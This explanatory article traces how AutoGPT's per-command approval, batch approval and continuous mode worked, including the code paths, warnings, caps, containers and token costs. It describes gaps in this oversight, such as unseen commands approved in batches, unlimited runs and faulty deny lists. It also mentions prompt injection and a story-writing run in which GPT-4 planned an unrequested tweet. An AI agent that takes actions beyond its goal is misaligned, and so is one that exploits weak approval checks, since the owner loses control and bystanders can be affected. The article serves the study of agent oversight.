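# Step-by-step approval and continuous mode in AutoGPT and other early autonomous agents

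## What was AutoGPT, and where did a person fit in?

AutoGPT is an open-source program that lets a large language model work towards a goal by issuing commands one after another. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, released it on 30 March 2023, at first under the spelling Auto-GPT. It ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about two weeks earlier. Chatbots of the time answered a message and then waited for the next one. AutoGPT took a goal from its user and had GPT-4 choose a first step, such as a web search. It carried out that step, gave GPT-4 the result and had it choose again. A program in which a model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result is called an agent.

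By default, AutoGPT used step approval, which meant it ran each command only after the user had authorised it. An optional setting, continuous mode, let it run commands without asking. The two settings involved very different levels of supervision, and everyone who installed AutoGPT chose between them, even if only by keeping the default.

### Origin and spread

Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, described Richards as the founder and lead developer of Significant Gravitas, a company that tries to apply software techniques from video games elsewhere. Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* dates a first version, called EntrepreneurGPT, to 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out and shortly before AutoGPT's release. The early description on GitHub, where Richards published the code, reflected this commercial origin by promising that the program would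 develop and manage businesses to increase net worth. Within weeks the developers had replaced this with a promise to pursue whatever goal the user set.

GitHub users can star a project as a bookmark or a sign of approval, and the daily star counts show how fast AutoGPT spread. Changelog Nightly's *Auto-GPT, MochiDiffusion, LMFlow, GPTeacher, ChatGPT-Plugins-Collection and more!* (2023), an issue of a daily newsletter about GitHub projects, listed it with 2,104 stars on 2 April, 1,509 of them gained that day. Later issues listed 15,804 stars on 7 April and 50,278 on 13 April, after a gain of 11,969 in a day. The next-fastest project on the 13 April list, Microsoft's DeepSpeed, gained 3,593. Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* gives a total of 187,900 for 1 November 2026, which ranks the project 40th on GitHub, and AutoGPT had more than a quarter of that total after two weeks.

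The star count doesn't show how many of the fifty thousand people ever started an agent, because starring the project takes one click and running it took much more work. Lifehacker told readers they would need an OpenAI API key (an access code for paid use of the company's models), a text editor, a copy of the code and an environment such as Docker to run it in. Other developers soon put browser versions online that removed most of this setup.

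### One cycle of the loop

One harmless task that people showed off in April 2023 was finding the best headphones. In Lifehacker's account, a user typed four goals: do market research on headphones, list the top five with their pros and cons, include the prices and save the analysis, and terminate once done. AutoGPT searched the web and saved the ranking in a plain text file.

Before the loop began, the user gave the agent a name and a one-sentence role. AutoGPT then repeated the loop until the task ended.

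1. The program assembled a prompt, the text that GPT-4 would receive. The name, role and goals went in near the top. Below them came fixed text with constraints, a list of available commands and the format for the answer, and then whatever had happened so far. The last line told GPT-4 to determine which command to use next.
2. GPT-4 replied with its reasoning and exactly one command. For the headphones, a natural first command would be a Google search, with a phrase like "best headphones 2023" as its argument.
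3. The program displayed the reasoning and the command and, once the user had authorised the command, ran it.
4. The program added the result, here a list of search results, to the record of the conversation, and the next cycle began with a prompt that included it.

In later cycles GPT-4 might propose opening one of the pages it had found, then another, and then writing the comparison to a file. The user's last goal, to terminate, had its own command, which shut the program down.

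A developer who posts on OpenAI's forum as stevenic spent a night running this loop by hand, pasting AutoGPT's prompt into GPT-4 and supplying the results himself. His write-up, *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, reproduces the prompt in full. His example goal was to write a short story about flowers. GPT-4's first reply began with commentary: a thought, the reasoning behind it, a bulleted plan, some self-criticism (it should avoid plagiarism and clichés) and a summary to show the user. It then gave a command to search for types of flowers and their meanings. Stevenic fed back a list of what different roses stand for, and GPT-4's next command was to start a second agent to think up story ideas.

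The order of those pieces matters because a language model writes from left to right, so reasoning can influence a command only if it comes first. In stevenic's version, the reasoning came first. An earlier version of the prompt, which the GitHub user choonkeat (2023) saved on 4 April, put the command before the reasoning. A model that followed this format wrote its reasoning too late to affect the command. A user who read that reasoning on screen before deciding whether to approve the command would have had no reason to suspect this.

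The loop also had a short memory. The prompt included a limit of about 4,000 words and an instruction to save anything important to a file immediately. In the headphones task, GPT-4 could lose a price it had found early on before it wrote the ranking, unless it had used a command to save it.

### What the commands could reach

GPT-4 itself could only produce text, and AutoGPT turned that text into actions, such as opening a web page or reading or writing a file. In the code that choonkeat saved, the program compared the name of the command with a fixed list and called the matching function. If the name matched nothing, the program told GPT-4 that the command was unknown, and if something went wrong, it sent GPT-4 the error message. This part of the code did not check whether a command was wise or safe, so any such judgement had to come earlier in the loop, from GPT-4 or from the user.

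The list of 4 April held 18 commands.

| Kind | What GPT-4 could request | Effect outside the chat window |
|---|---|---|
| Search and browsing | A Google search; the contents of a web page | Small: requests go out to other people's servers and text comes back |
| Files | Reading, writing, adding to or deleting a file | Changes on the user's disk, including the loss of files |
| Code | An evaluation of some code, an improved version, or tests for it; running a Python file | None for the first three, which only return more text from a model; running a file does whatever the code in it does |
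| Helper agents | Starting, messaging, listing or deleting agents that ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5 | More charges on the user's OpenAI account |
| Memory | Adding, overwriting or deleting a note | None |
| Ending | Declaring the task complete | The program shuts down |

By the time of stevenic's post, the list had grown to 20 commands. The memory commands were gone, and GPT-4 could now search through files, copy a code repository from the internet, generate an image, do nothing, or send a tweet. Commands for using the computer's shell, which would let GPT-4 operate the computer much as a person at a keyboard does, appeared on the list only if the user had switched them on.

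Running a Python file was the most open-ended command on the list, because GPT-4 could first write the file and then propose running it. Together, the two commands could do nearly anything that the user's set-up allowed a program to do. Evaluating code, listed next to it, sounded similar but could do far less. As stevenic pointed out, it only sent the code to a model, which produced a guess at the answer. Someone approving commands by their names alone could easily have worried more about evaluating code than about running a file.

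Sending a tweet was the command with the most obvious public effect. Stevenic's only goal was a short story about flowers, but GPT-4's first plan ended with sending the finished story to the user by tweet, which nobody had asked for. Stevenic was working by hand, with no program behind the prompt to post anything, but the plan showed that even a harmless goal could lead to steps that reached beyond the user's own machine.

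Kahn raised a related worry that an agent might buy things or make appointments its user had not intended. AutoGPT's own list had no command for either, but a Python script could in principle do both. Gizmodo's *Yo dawg, I heard you like AI…* reported that some users said they had ordered food or booked flights through a platform built on AutoGPT. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist whom Kahn interviewed, thought the most immediate danger was a large bill from OpenAI, which charged for every call to the model.

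### Two places for a person

A user could influence the process at two points. The first was the start, when the user wrote the role and the goals. These stayed in the prompt for every cycle, so a careless phrase affected everything that followed. The headphones user wrote four clear goals, specifying how many products to compare, what to record about each and when to stop.

The user's other point of input came once per cycle, after GPT-4 had proposed a command and before the program ran it. The user could authorise that command or a whole batch, end the program, or type feedback for GPT-4 to read. A minimal version of the headphones task, with one search, one web page, one saved file and the closing command, would have prompted the user four times. A real run probably did so considerably more often. The user had already incurred OpenAI's charge for the proposal when the prompt appeared,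 so rejecting a command avoided only any cost of running it.

GPT-4 had no good way to start a conversation with the user. The prompt told it to make its decisions "independently without seeking user assistance", the constraints repeated this, and neither list of commands included one for asking a question. If the headphones user had forgotten to mention a budget, GPT-4 could guess one or ignore it, and the user would have to notice the gap in a proposed command and type in the figure. When Stevenic began writing a replacement for AutoGPT, he called a command for asking the user questions his key addition.

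The program waited for the user's permission at every step, even though its prompt instructed the model to act as if nobody was there to help.

### "Fully autonomously"

By default, users had to give permission for each task, as Gizmodo reported, and letting the agent run freely was an option. Yet the README, the project's introductory page on GitHub, presented Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* as one of the first examples of GPT-4 "running fully autonomously". Taken literally, that phrase fitted only continuous mode. In early April, the same README advised against using that mode.

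On a more charitable reading, AutoGPT did make GPT-4 autonomous in deciding what to do. ChatGPT users had to think of every next message, while AutoGPT users only had to let the agent proceed with the steps it chose. By default, though, GPT-4 could not carry out those steps without the user's approval. The README did not make this distinction, and neither did some of the press coverage. Lifehacker told readers that AutoGPT needed a single prompt and then no further input, which describes continuous mode but omits the approval request that a new user would see within the first minute. The one-line summary on GitHub was more careful, calling the project an "attempt" to make GPT-4 fully autonomous. AutoGPT's developers later described the original agent as "semi-autonomous" in their documentation, which seems about right.

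The wording probably had some effect on what people expected. Someone who installed a fully autonomous agent and then had to approve a Google search could reasonably see the approval request as a nuisance or a sign that the program was unfinished, even though it was the main safeguard available.

The disclaimer in AutoGPT's README made users "solely responsible for any decisions and actions" they took based on the program's output. Users also accepted the risk of data loss and system failure, and were responsible for monitoring their own spending. The same terms applied whether users read every command before approving it or had turned off the approval prompts.

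## What happened each time AutoGPT asked for approval?

About sixty lines of Python produced AutoGPT's approval request, in a file that ran the whole loop. Users uploaded copies of that file to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code. One copy appears to date from the second half of April 2023, and another looks slightly older. A Japanese walkthrough of the source code, *[2023年4月版]Auto-GPTのコードを解き明かす。驚異のAIハック!~その2* (2023), published on 18 April, reproduces what seems to be an even earlier version. All three versions handle the user's answers in nearly the same way.

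AutoGPT's code read the user's reply as a line of text and compared it with a few fixed answers. Those comparisons determined how a user could object to a command and how much a single approval allowed. The walkthrough's author wrote that this part of the code had little worth remarking on, which is fair if we consider only the programming.

### What the user saw

Before each request, the program printed GPT-4's commentary and then a line with the command's name and arguments. For the first step of the headphones task, that line would have looked roughly like "COMMAND = google ARGUMENTS = {'input': 'best headphones 2023'}". A last line listed the possible answers, and the program waited until the user replied.

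By default, AutoGPT asked for approval before each action, although its README described the request as coming after each one. The program asked when a counter was at 0, and the start-up code set the counter to 0, so even the first command needed approval.

AutoGPT showed the arguments in raw Python notation. A search phrase was easy to read this way, but a command to write a file was harder, because its argument included the file's entire text. Python displays line breaks in that text as "\n", so a sixty-line script would have appeared as one unbroken string. If GPT-4 later proposed running the script, the screen would have shown only the file's name. The user could open the file in an editor before answering, but nothing on the screen suggested doing so.

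AutoGPT also had an optional speech mode, which announced "I want to execute" and the name of the command but left out the arguments. Someone listening from across the room would know that the proposed command would delete a file, but not which file.

### The possible answers

In the later of the two copied versions, the program sorted answers as follows.

| What the user typed | What happened to the command | What happened next |
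|---|---|---|
| y | It ran | The program asked again about the next command |
| y -N, with a number for N | It ran | The program asked again once N commands had run |
| n | It did not run | The whole program ended |
| Any other text | It did not run | GPT-4 received the text and proposed something else |
| Nothing, only the Enter key | Nothing yet | The program reported invalid input and waited for another answer |

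The program accepted a capital Y as approval, but it treated "yes" like any other text. A user who typed "yes" blocked the command and sent the word to GPT-4 as feedback. Users also couldn't approve a command and comment on it in the same reply. Typing "y, but skip the sponsored reviews", for example, blocked the command and sent that text to GPT-4 as feedback.

A stray word therefore stopped a command instead of running it, as a safeguard should. The mistake would have used one more call to GPT-4, and the user might have wondered why the search had not happened.

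Answering "n" ended the AutoGPT session, whereas most programs that ask a yes-or-no question treat "no" as a refusal of only the action just proposed. The on-screen text explained this, but it was easy to underestimate how much would be lost by quitting. AutoGPT's start-up code began every session with an empty conversation and an emptied memory. Significant Gravitas' README from mid-April mentions one exception, for users who stored the memory in a database called Redis and changed a setting. Otherwise, a user who quit after twenty cycles of research would keep only the files that the agent had saved.

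To refuse one command and carry on, the user had to type some text, because the program had no key for skipping a command. Typing "no" was enough, since it counted as other text, but typing "n" shut the agent down. The list of answers on the screen didn't mention that "no" would work.

The older copied version had an even shorter way to refuse, apparently by accident. It did not check for an empty line, so pressing Enter on its own counted as empty feedback. The command did not run, and GPT-4 received an empty comment. Many command-line programs treat Enter as accepting the default, so some users probably pressed it to approve a command and refused it without being told. The later version showed an error message instead, which prevented these accidental refusals but also meant that users had to type something to refuse a command.

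### Typed feedback

Feedback was the most useful answer for steering the agent, but the README's usage section mentioned it only in the sentence introducing the other answers. Those answers, "y", "y -N" and "n", each had their own line.

The user looking for headphones who had forgotten to set a budget could answer the first proposed search with "only headphones under $100". The program then dropped the search and replaced the command's name with an internal label, "human_feedback". It put the user's sentence, marked as human feedback, where the search results would have gone. In the next cycle, GPT-4 received that sentence and proposed another command, probably a search that included the budget, and the program asked the user to approve that one too.

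A user could not edit a command directly. If GPT-4 proposed the right search with the wrong year, changing "2022" to "2023" meant writing a request in English, paying for another reply and checking the new command. To fix one bad line in a long file, GPT-4 would have to write the whole file again, and might change other lines. Approving the flawed command and correcting the mistake afterwards would often have been easier.

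Feedback still mattered because little else in a session could change. According to the Japanese walkthrough, the core of the method is that the main prompt stays the same throughout, and the agent's output improves only as history and the user's interjections accumulate. A correction typed in cycle 3 was added to that history, and by cycle 30 everything added since could weaken its influence.

### One answer for five commands

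Batch approval used the same counter to let a user approve several commands with one answer. When the user typed "y -5", the program read "-5" as a number, dropped the minus sign and set the counter to 5. It lowered the counter by one for each command it ran and asked again when the counter returned to 0.

Here is how that would go in an imagined run of the headphones task.

| Cycle | What GPT-4 proposes | Counter at that point | Does the program ask? | Counter after the command |
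|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for headphones | 0 | Yes, and the user types "y -5", which sets it to 5 | 4 |
| 2 | Open a review site | 4 | No | 3 |
| 3 | Open a second review site | 3 | No | 2 |
| 4 | Write the ranking to a file | 2 | No | 1 |
| 5 | Add prices to the file | 1 | No | 0 |
| 6 | Declare the task complete | 0 | Yes | Depends on the answer |

If the user enters "y -5", AutoGPT runs five commands, of which the user has seen only the first. The command on screen counts as one of the five, so "y -1" does the same as "y".

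When the user answered, GPT-4 had written only the first of the five commands and a rough plan. It would choose the second command after reading the search results, and the third after reading the review site. The plan gave the user some idea of what they were approving, especially for a routine task. But GPT-4 wrote a new plan in every cycle, and the program never checked later commands against the plan the user had seen.

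During a batch, the program printed each command along with GPT-4's reasoning, and then the result, without pausing. A user could follow everything by watching, but the program didn't accept feedback until the batch was over. It then asked about the next command without summarizing what it had done.

Batches also made the problem with scripts worse. If GPT-4 wrote a script as the third command of a batch and proposed running it just after the batch ended, the program would ask for approval. But the request would contain only a file name, and the script's text would already have scrolled past, so the user would in effect be approving code that nobody had looked at.

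The code set no upper limit on N. It accepted "y -5000" as readily as "y -5", with no confirmation prompt, so a typo could approve 50 commands instead of 5. Most other typos were harmless. The program treated both "y 5" and "y-5" as feedback and did not run the command. Users also could not limit a batch to certain commands, such as approving the next ten searches but not file deletions.

During a batch, the program behaved just as it did in continuous mode. A single line of code made it ask for approval only if continuous mode was off and the counter was at 0. The on-screen text described "y -N" as running N "continuous commands". Yet the README, which advised against continuous mode, listed "y -N" as an ordinary way to use the program, with no warning. A user who followed that advice could still get the same behaviour for a thousand commands by typing "y -1000" at the usual prompt.

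These early versions of AutoGPT had no way to cancel the rest of a batch and return to step approval. If the user pressed Ctrl+C while the program was waiting for an answer, it printed that the user had interrupted it and quit. The loop had no code to handle an interruption during a batch, so Ctrl+C would normally end the program there too. A user who had typed "y -50" and disliked the eighth command could either let the remaining 42 run or lose the session.

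The counter fell only when the program ran a command. If a reply from GPT-4 contained no usable command, the program recorded an error and called GPT-4 again without lowering the counter. A batch of five commands could therefore take more than five paid calls. If the replies had stayed malformed, the program would have kept calling GPT-4 without running anything or asking the user.

The later copied version had another fault, in how it stored the command's name and arguments. The variables that held them kept their values from one cycle to the next, and when GPT-4's reply was too garbled for the program to repair, the program skipped the step that updated them. Judging from the code, it would then offer the previous command again or, during a batch, run it again without asking. A repeat would be harmless if the command opened a web page, but it would duplicate text if the command added to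 a file. Under step approval, an attentive user might notice the repeat because the request would show a familiar command with no new reasoning above it.

### What an approval covered

The user approved a command based on its text, before seeing its result. With "browse_website", the user could judge whether the address looked sensible, but could not see what the page contained or how GPT-4 would interpret it until the program had fetched it. That is usually good enough for a search or a web page, because the user can object at the next request. If the command deletes a file or runs a script, the next request comes too late to prevent it.

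Users could learn much more from the text of some requests than from others. If the user knew what was in a file, a request to delete it showed almost the whole effect. A request to start a helper agent included the helper's task and instructions, but not what it would answer. A request to run a Python file, the most open-ended command, showed almost nothing about what would happen. The program displayed all these requests in the same layout and colour.

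Approval did not guarantee that a command would run, either. If GPT-4 proposed a shell command and the user had not enabled shell commands in the settings, the program still asked for approval. When the user entered "y", the program did not run the command. It sent GPT-4 a message saying that shell commands were off and that it should not try to get around the restriction. GPT-4 could also get a command's name wrong, so the user might approve a command that did not exist. The program detected both problems only after asking, so users had to review commands that could not run.

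### What the model learned of the answer

After each cycle, the program saved a record to memory, which it could draw on when building later prompts. The record contained GPT-4's full reply, the result, and a field called "Human Feedback". This field contained any feedback the user had typed, or the phrase "GENERATE NEXT COMMAND JSON" if the user had typed "y". (JSON is the structured text format GPT-4 had to answer in.)

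That phrase is an instruction to produce another command, not a statement of approval, and the memory held no more explicit record of the user's consent. GPT-4 had to infer whether the command had run from whether the memory contained a result or, after a refusal, a human comment in its place.

Approving commands in batches made the record even less clear. The program kept the user's last answer in a variable and did not clear it between commands in a batch. All five commands approved with "y -5" therefore went into memory with the same phrase in the feedback field, even though the user had seen only the first before it ran. On screen, the banner "COMMAND AUTHORISED BY USER" appeared after the user's answer but not for the next four commands. The memory did not record this difference, so it could not show which commands the user had reviewed.

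Quitting left no record, because the program stopped before it reached the line that saved one. This made little difference to the agent, since the next session would normally begin with an empty memory. But it meant that quitting, the strongest objection a user could make, gave GPT-4 no information.

The two copied versions differ in how they passed the user's answer to GPT-4 in the next cycle. OpenAI's interface labels each message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant (the model itself). The older version added the answer as the newest message under the user label. For example, in one run of Significant Gravitas' program, the agent looked up the weather and packing advice for Dublin. In the log, a user message that reads "GENERATE NEXT COMMAND JSON" follows the search results, although the user had typed "y".

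The later version always ended the prompt with the instruction to determine the next command. According to a comment in the code, intervening material such as memories and earlier messages could distract the model and make it forget this instruction. The user's typed feedback now appeared slightly earlier in the prompt, under the system label, which the program also used for command results. Only the opening words therefore distinguished a user's correction from the text of a web page. The change probably made GPT-4 more reliable at producing a command, but may also have made it slightly more likely to overlook the user's feedback.

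### How the prompt changed

Before the project documented one-letter answers, Significant Gravitas told users in an early README to type "NEXT COMMAND" to authorise the agent to continue and "exit" to leave. That README, which still featured the demonstration video of 30 March, didn't mention batches. The phrase that the program later sent to GPT-4 after a user typed "y" seems to derive from "NEXT COMMAND". If so, users originally typed the model's instruction themselves, and "y" began as an abbreviation for it.

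A comment in the code suggests yet another interface, in which the user would press Enter to continue or Escape to exit. The lines below the comment don't offer those options, and in the later version pressing Enter produced an error. The comment may be left over from an interface that existed before the release, or from one that was planned but never built. GPT-4 annotated the code for the Japanese walkthrough and kept the description of Enter and Escape, in Japanese, directly above the code that contradicted it.

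By mid-April the accepted answers had settled. The code in the walkthrough of 18 April accepted "y", "y -N", "n" and free text, and a README featuring a new video dated 16 April listed the first three. The README in a copy of AutoGPT packaged as version 0.2.2 has the same list. Batch approval ("y -N") therefore arrived within about three weeks of the release. If a user updated the program but followed the old instructions, typing "NEXT COMMAND" now blocked the command, and typing "exit" sent the word to GPT-4 and left the program running.

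Auto-GPT later added the answer "S", for self-feedback. A guide to the program on the Finxter blog explains that users started this mode by entering S at the prompt, and warns that it raised costs. The guide dates from around version 0.4.0, since it mentions a setting introduced in that release. Auto-GPT's documentation described self-feedback as the agent verifying its actions and checking whether they fitted its goals. Users who were unsure about a command could now have it reviewed without writing any feedback themselves. But a language model did the review, and it could easily miss the misunderstanding that had produced a bad command.

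Several changes in the following releases affected the approval screen but not the choice it offered. According to AutoGPT's *Releases*, version 0.4.1 added keyboard navigation at the command line, which would mostly have helped people typing feedback, and extra line breaks to separate the sections of the output. Version 0.4.3 began to filter ANSI escape codes out of GPT-4's printed thoughts. Terminals treat these codes as instructions to change colours, move the cursor or erase text, so without the filter, a reply containing them could have changed what the user saw before deciding.

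Version 0.4.4, which came after OpenAI's general release of GPT-4 to developers in July 2023, made the keys configurable. The *Options* page of AutoGPT's documentation lists a setting for the response that authorises a command, with "y" as the default. AutoGPT's settings file from 2024 has a matching setting for the exit key, with "n" as the default. These are the same two letters AutoGPT used in April 2023. A French speaker could presumably switch to "o" for "oui", and a cautious user could perhaps choose something slower to type.

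The developers later renamed the original agent AutoGPT Classic. Its documentation says that the user still has to authorise every action, which omits batch approval and continuous mode. It describes asking for consent only for selected actions as a feature for a later stage of the project.

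## What did continuous mode remove, and what limits remained?

Users turned on continuous mode by adding "--continuous" or "-c" to the command that started AutoGPT. AutoGPT's start-up code turned the mode off at the beginning of every session and turned it back on only if it found that flag. The settings file, where users kept their API key and other preferences, had no entry for continuous mode, so they had to add the flag each time they wanted to use it.

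The project also supplied scripts that started AutoGPT in continuous mode, even though it advised against using the mode. A copy of AutoGPT on Hugging Face includes the Windows script, run_continuous.bat, which let users turn off approval requests with a double click. The project had a similar script for Mac and Linux.

Auto-GPT's list of start-up options described the flag only as "Enable Continuous Mode", while the description of the option that let the agent download files began with "Dangerous". Someone who read only this list could have concluded that downloading files was the riskier choice.

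The option "-y" only skipped some questions at the start of the session and left step approval on, but it was also easy to misread because many command-line programs use it to mean "yes to everything". If a user had saved the agent's role and goals in a file, combining "-y" with "-c" let the agent start and run without further input.

### The loop without the question

Auto-GPT used the same loop in both modes. In continuous mode, it still showed the user each command's name and arguments, as it did under step-by-step approval, but then ran the command without asking for approval.

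Continuous mode skipped all the code that read the user's answers to approval requests, so the user could no longer type feedback or refuse an action. Suppose the headphones user noticed in the third cycle that the agent was comparing $400 models. Under step approval, they could type in a budget, but in continuous mode they had to stop the program and start again with better goals, normally with an empty memory.

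Waiting for approval also limited what the agent could do and spend while the user was away. If a user went to lunch under step approval, the agent made one proposal and then waited, at no further cost, until the user came back. In continuous mode, it kept working and spending.

The loop gave the model no indication of which mode it was in. The prompt's instruction to work without the user's help was misleading under step approval but accurate in continuous mode. The memory was also accurate in continuous mode, because its "Human Feedback" field stayed blank. During a batch, the program filled that field with the phrase that stood for a "y".

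The late-April version repeated the previous command after a garbled reply. This was more serious in continuous mode, because nobody had to approve the repeat. If several garbled replies came in a row, the program could add the same paragraph to a file several times before anyone looked.

### The continuous limit

A user could limit the number of cycles by adding "--continuous-limit", or "-l", and a number. The program checked its count at the start of each cycle, before calling the model. With a limit of 5, it completed five cycles, printed that it had reached the limit, and ended the session, so the user did not pay for a sixth proposal.

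The program closed when it reached the limit, whereas finishing a batch brought back the approval request. Under a limit of 3, a headphones agent that planned to save its ranking in the fourth cycle would lose all its research. The limit therefore worked well for stopping a runaway agent but poorly for periodic checks.

Auto-GPT's configuration set the continuous-mode limit to 0 by default, and the loop enforced only limits above 0, so a user who typed only "--continuous" got an unlimited run. Judging from the code, a negative number had the same result, even though the start-up screen would have displayed it as the limit. If a user set a limit without turning on continuous mode, the program did not start and showed a message explaining why.

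Windows users could also lose the cap, because the Windows script passed on only the "--continuous" flag. A user who typed "run_continuous.bat --continuous-limit 50" would have started an unlimited run, with only a missing line on the start-up screen to show it. The script for Mac and Linux may have had a similar problem, since AutoGPT's release notes for version 0.2.2 list a fix to make it pass on all arguments correctly.

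The limit counted every cycle, even those in which the model's reply was unusable. This made it stricter than the batch counter, which did not go down after an unusable reply. One cycle could include more than one paid call, because commands that started a helper agent or evaluated code made further calls of their own.

### What the warning covered

When a user turned on continuous mode, the program printed "Continuous Mode: ENABLED" and a warning, then carried on without asking for confirmation. According to the warning, the mode was "not recommended" and "potentially dangerous", it might cause the agent to "run forever" or "carry out actions you would not usually authorise", and users should proceed at their own risk. The README had the same wording under a heading with a skull.

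The warning "not recommended" expressed the developers' opinion of continuous mode without naming any harm. It was also the same for every set-up, although an agent that could only search the web and save notes was much less dangerous than one with access to the computer's shell.

"Run forever" was more concrete. The likely harm was a large bill, but the warning left out money, so a new user might have expected nothing worse than having to close the program. It also left out the continuous limit, which the developers had built for this problem and could have described in one more sentence.

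The phrase about actions "you would not usually authorise" came closest to describing what the user was giving up. It covered a wide range of harms, from a pointless search to a deleted file, but didn't mention that some were permanent or explain why an agent might take such actions. The model could make a mistake, follow a badly worded goal too literally, or follow instructions aimed at language models on a web page it read, a problem known as prompt injection. A user who trusted their own goals and did not know about prompt injection had little reason to expect trouble.

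The warning "Use at your own risk" assigned responsibility to the user, again without specifying any harm. It implied that the user bore the risk, but an agent that could tweet or send requests to other people's servers could also cause trouble for people who had never heard of AutoGPT.

The warning for file downloads was more practical. It told users to monitor what the agent downloaded and, in capital letters, never to open files they weren't sure of. A similar warning for continuous mode could have told users to set a limit, run the program in an isolated environment and stay nearby.

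The developers hardly changed the warning afterwards. Auto-GPT's *Usage*, a documentation page from mid-2023, put "NOT" in capitals and switched to the American spelling "authorize". AutoGPT's user guide, still online in November 2026, has the same wording. It lists the continuous limit among the start-up options, but still not next to the warning.

Version 0.3.0 introduced plugins, which let other developers add new abilities, and the release notes suggested connecting the agent to a calendar or a garage door. The "actions you would not usually authorise" now included many more than in April 2023, and users had to know which plugins were installed to guess what those actions might be.

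### What the disclaimer added

The README's disclaimer, which was more detailed than the warning, made users responsible for the program's actions and costs. In it, Significant Gravitas acknowledged that the agent might act in ways that broke the law or went against normal business practice, and required the user to ensure that its actions complied. Under step approval, a user could try to do this, at least for commands whose text showed what they would do. Continuous mode removed the best opportunity to check, because the user learned of each command only as the program ran it, but the disclaimer still required the user to ensure that every action was lawful.

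Users also agreed to cover the developers' losses and reasonable legal fees if their use of the program led to a claim. Such a clause matters most when someone other than the user is harmed and sues, so the disclaimer accounted for possible harm to other people, which the warning had not mentioned.

Free software usually comes without a warranty, and the developers probably didn't write these terms with continuous mode in mind. But the changelog for a later version, 0.4.0, lists a "legal warning on continuous run", in addition to the older warning about danger.

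### Limits that did not depend on approval

Several other restrictions worked the same way whether or not anyone approved the commands. Some were on by default, but users had to know about the others and set them up.

| Limit | What it restricted | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl+C | Ended the program | The user, while the agent was running |
| Workspace | Kept file commands inside one folder | Nobody; on by default |
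| Container for Python files | Kept scripts away from the rest of the disk | Nobody, if Docker was installed |
| Container for all of AutoGPT | Kept the whole program away from the rest of the computer | The user, when installing |
| Shell access | Blocked shell commands | Nobody; shell access was off by default |
| Allowed and denied shell commands (from version 0.4.0) | Narrowed shell access once it was on | The user, in the settings |
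| Disabled commands (from version 0.3.1) | Removed chosen commands | The user; none disabled by default |
| Spending limit at OpenAI | Capped charges to the account | The user, on OpenAI's website |

Pressing Ctrl+C was the only way a user could intervene during a continuous run, so someone had to be at the keyboard and notice a problem. It also couldn't undo anything the agent had already done. Version 0.4.0 added a way to interrupt "continuous runs", but the detailed changelog refers to batches approved with "y -N". The documentation still described Ctrl+C as the way to exit the program in continuous mode. Exiting later became less disruptive, because the version in the 2026 guide saves the agent's state on exit and lets the user resume later.

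Auto-GPT's settings file restricted file operations to a folder called auto_gpt_workspace. Before reading, writing or deleting a file, the program worked out the file's full location and returned an error if it was outside the folder. The agent could not use its file commands to delete the user's photos elsewhere on the computer, but it could still delete its own work inside the folder, such as a headphone ranking it had saved earlier.

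Version 0.2.2 let users turn this restriction off. The 2026 guide advises against doing so unless AutoGPT is running somewhere it can do no damage. The restriction applied to file commands, so even with it on, an agent with shell access could presumably reach files elsewhere on the disk.

**Containers.** A container is an isolated environment in which a program can normally reach only the files the user has shared with it. Docker is the best-known software for creating one. If AutoGPT was running directly on the user's computer, it ran Python files in a temporary container that, according to Auto-GPT's security advisory, was not meant to access files outside the workspace. This made running Python files, the most open-ended command on AutoGPT's list, considerably safer. The command failed if the user had not installed Docker, and version 0.2.2 added a prompt to install it.

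Users could also run all of AutoGPT in a container, which protected the rest of the computer from all its commands. AutoGPT then ran Python files in that same container. A harmful script would have had less access to the user's documents but more access to AutoGPT's own files and, presumably, the OpenAI key.

AutoGPT versions 0.4.1 and 0.4.2 had a flaw that could let code from the model overwrite Python files outside the workspace. The developers fixed it in version 0.4.3. Containers don't normally cut a program off from the internet, so a script running in one could still send data or requests to other computers.

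From version 0.3.1, users could disable whole groups of commands, and the 2026 guide explains how to disable commands by name. For the headphones task, a user could have disabled every command that ran code without losing anything they needed. This would have made a continuous run much safer, but the user had to work out in advance which commands the task would need.

In version 0.4.0, the developers removed one risky command, which let agents send tweets. Users who wanted an agent to post in public then had to install a plugin.

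**Shell commands.** From version 0.4.0, users who turned on shell access could list commands to allow or deny. The next release fixed "inverted logic" in the handling of denied commands, which suggests that a user who listed a dangerous command to block it may have permitted it instead. With step-by-step approval, the user would still have seen the command before it ran, but in continuous mode the faulty list may have been the only safeguard.

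The same concern applies to anyone who runs the original agent today. AutoGPT's *Introduction* to the Classic version warns that the developers no longer provide security support, update the outside software it relies on or fix its problems. If someone finds another flaw like the one in version 0.4.1, users in continuous mode will have no fix and no approval request to protect them.

### What a continuous run could cost

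In 2023, OpenAI charged for GPT-4 by the token, a unit of text usually a little shorter than a word. The price was $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens.

Suppose each step sends GPT-4 a prompt of 7,000 tokens and receives a reply of 500. The input costs $0.21 and the output $0.03, or $0.24 per step. At one step every 30 seconds, the cost would build up as follows.

| Length of run | Steps | Cost |
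|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 50 | $12 |
| 1 hour | 120 | $28.80 |
| 8 hours | 960 | $230.40 |

Almost all of this money pays for input, because the program resent its instructions and recent history with every call. Fifty approved steps would also have cost $12. But if the user went to bed, an agent under step approval would have made one more proposal for $0.24 and waited until morning, while an agent in continuous mode with no limit could have spent about $230 by then.

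The actual cost would vary a lot. The first few prompts in a session would be shorter and cheaper, while helper agents and other commands that called a model would add to the bill. The choice of model mattered even more. Auto-GPT was presented as a GPT-4 experiment, but the late-April version used GPT-3.5, which was far cheaper, to choose commands unless the user changed the settings. Version 0.4.4 made GPT-4 the default for this job again, and the release notes included a reminder to review settings because of the higher cost.

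That late-April version also kept prompts shorter. By default, it allowed 4,000 tokens per call and reserved 1,000 of them for the reply. If a user had switched it to GPT-4 without changing that limit, a call with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would have cost $0.12, and the eight-hour run about $115.

A user could choose a continuous limit to fit a budget. At $0.24 per step, a limit of 20 would keep the main calls under $5. But this depended on a good guess about prompt length, and it didn't cover calls that the commands made.

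A spending limit at OpenAI was more dependable, because it applied to the account's total charges and did not rely on AutoGPT's code. The README recommended setting up "any necessary limits or alerts", though an alert would not stop a run while the user was asleep. A limit of $20 would have stopped the run in this example after 83 steps, but any of those steps could still have overwritten the user's work in the workspace.

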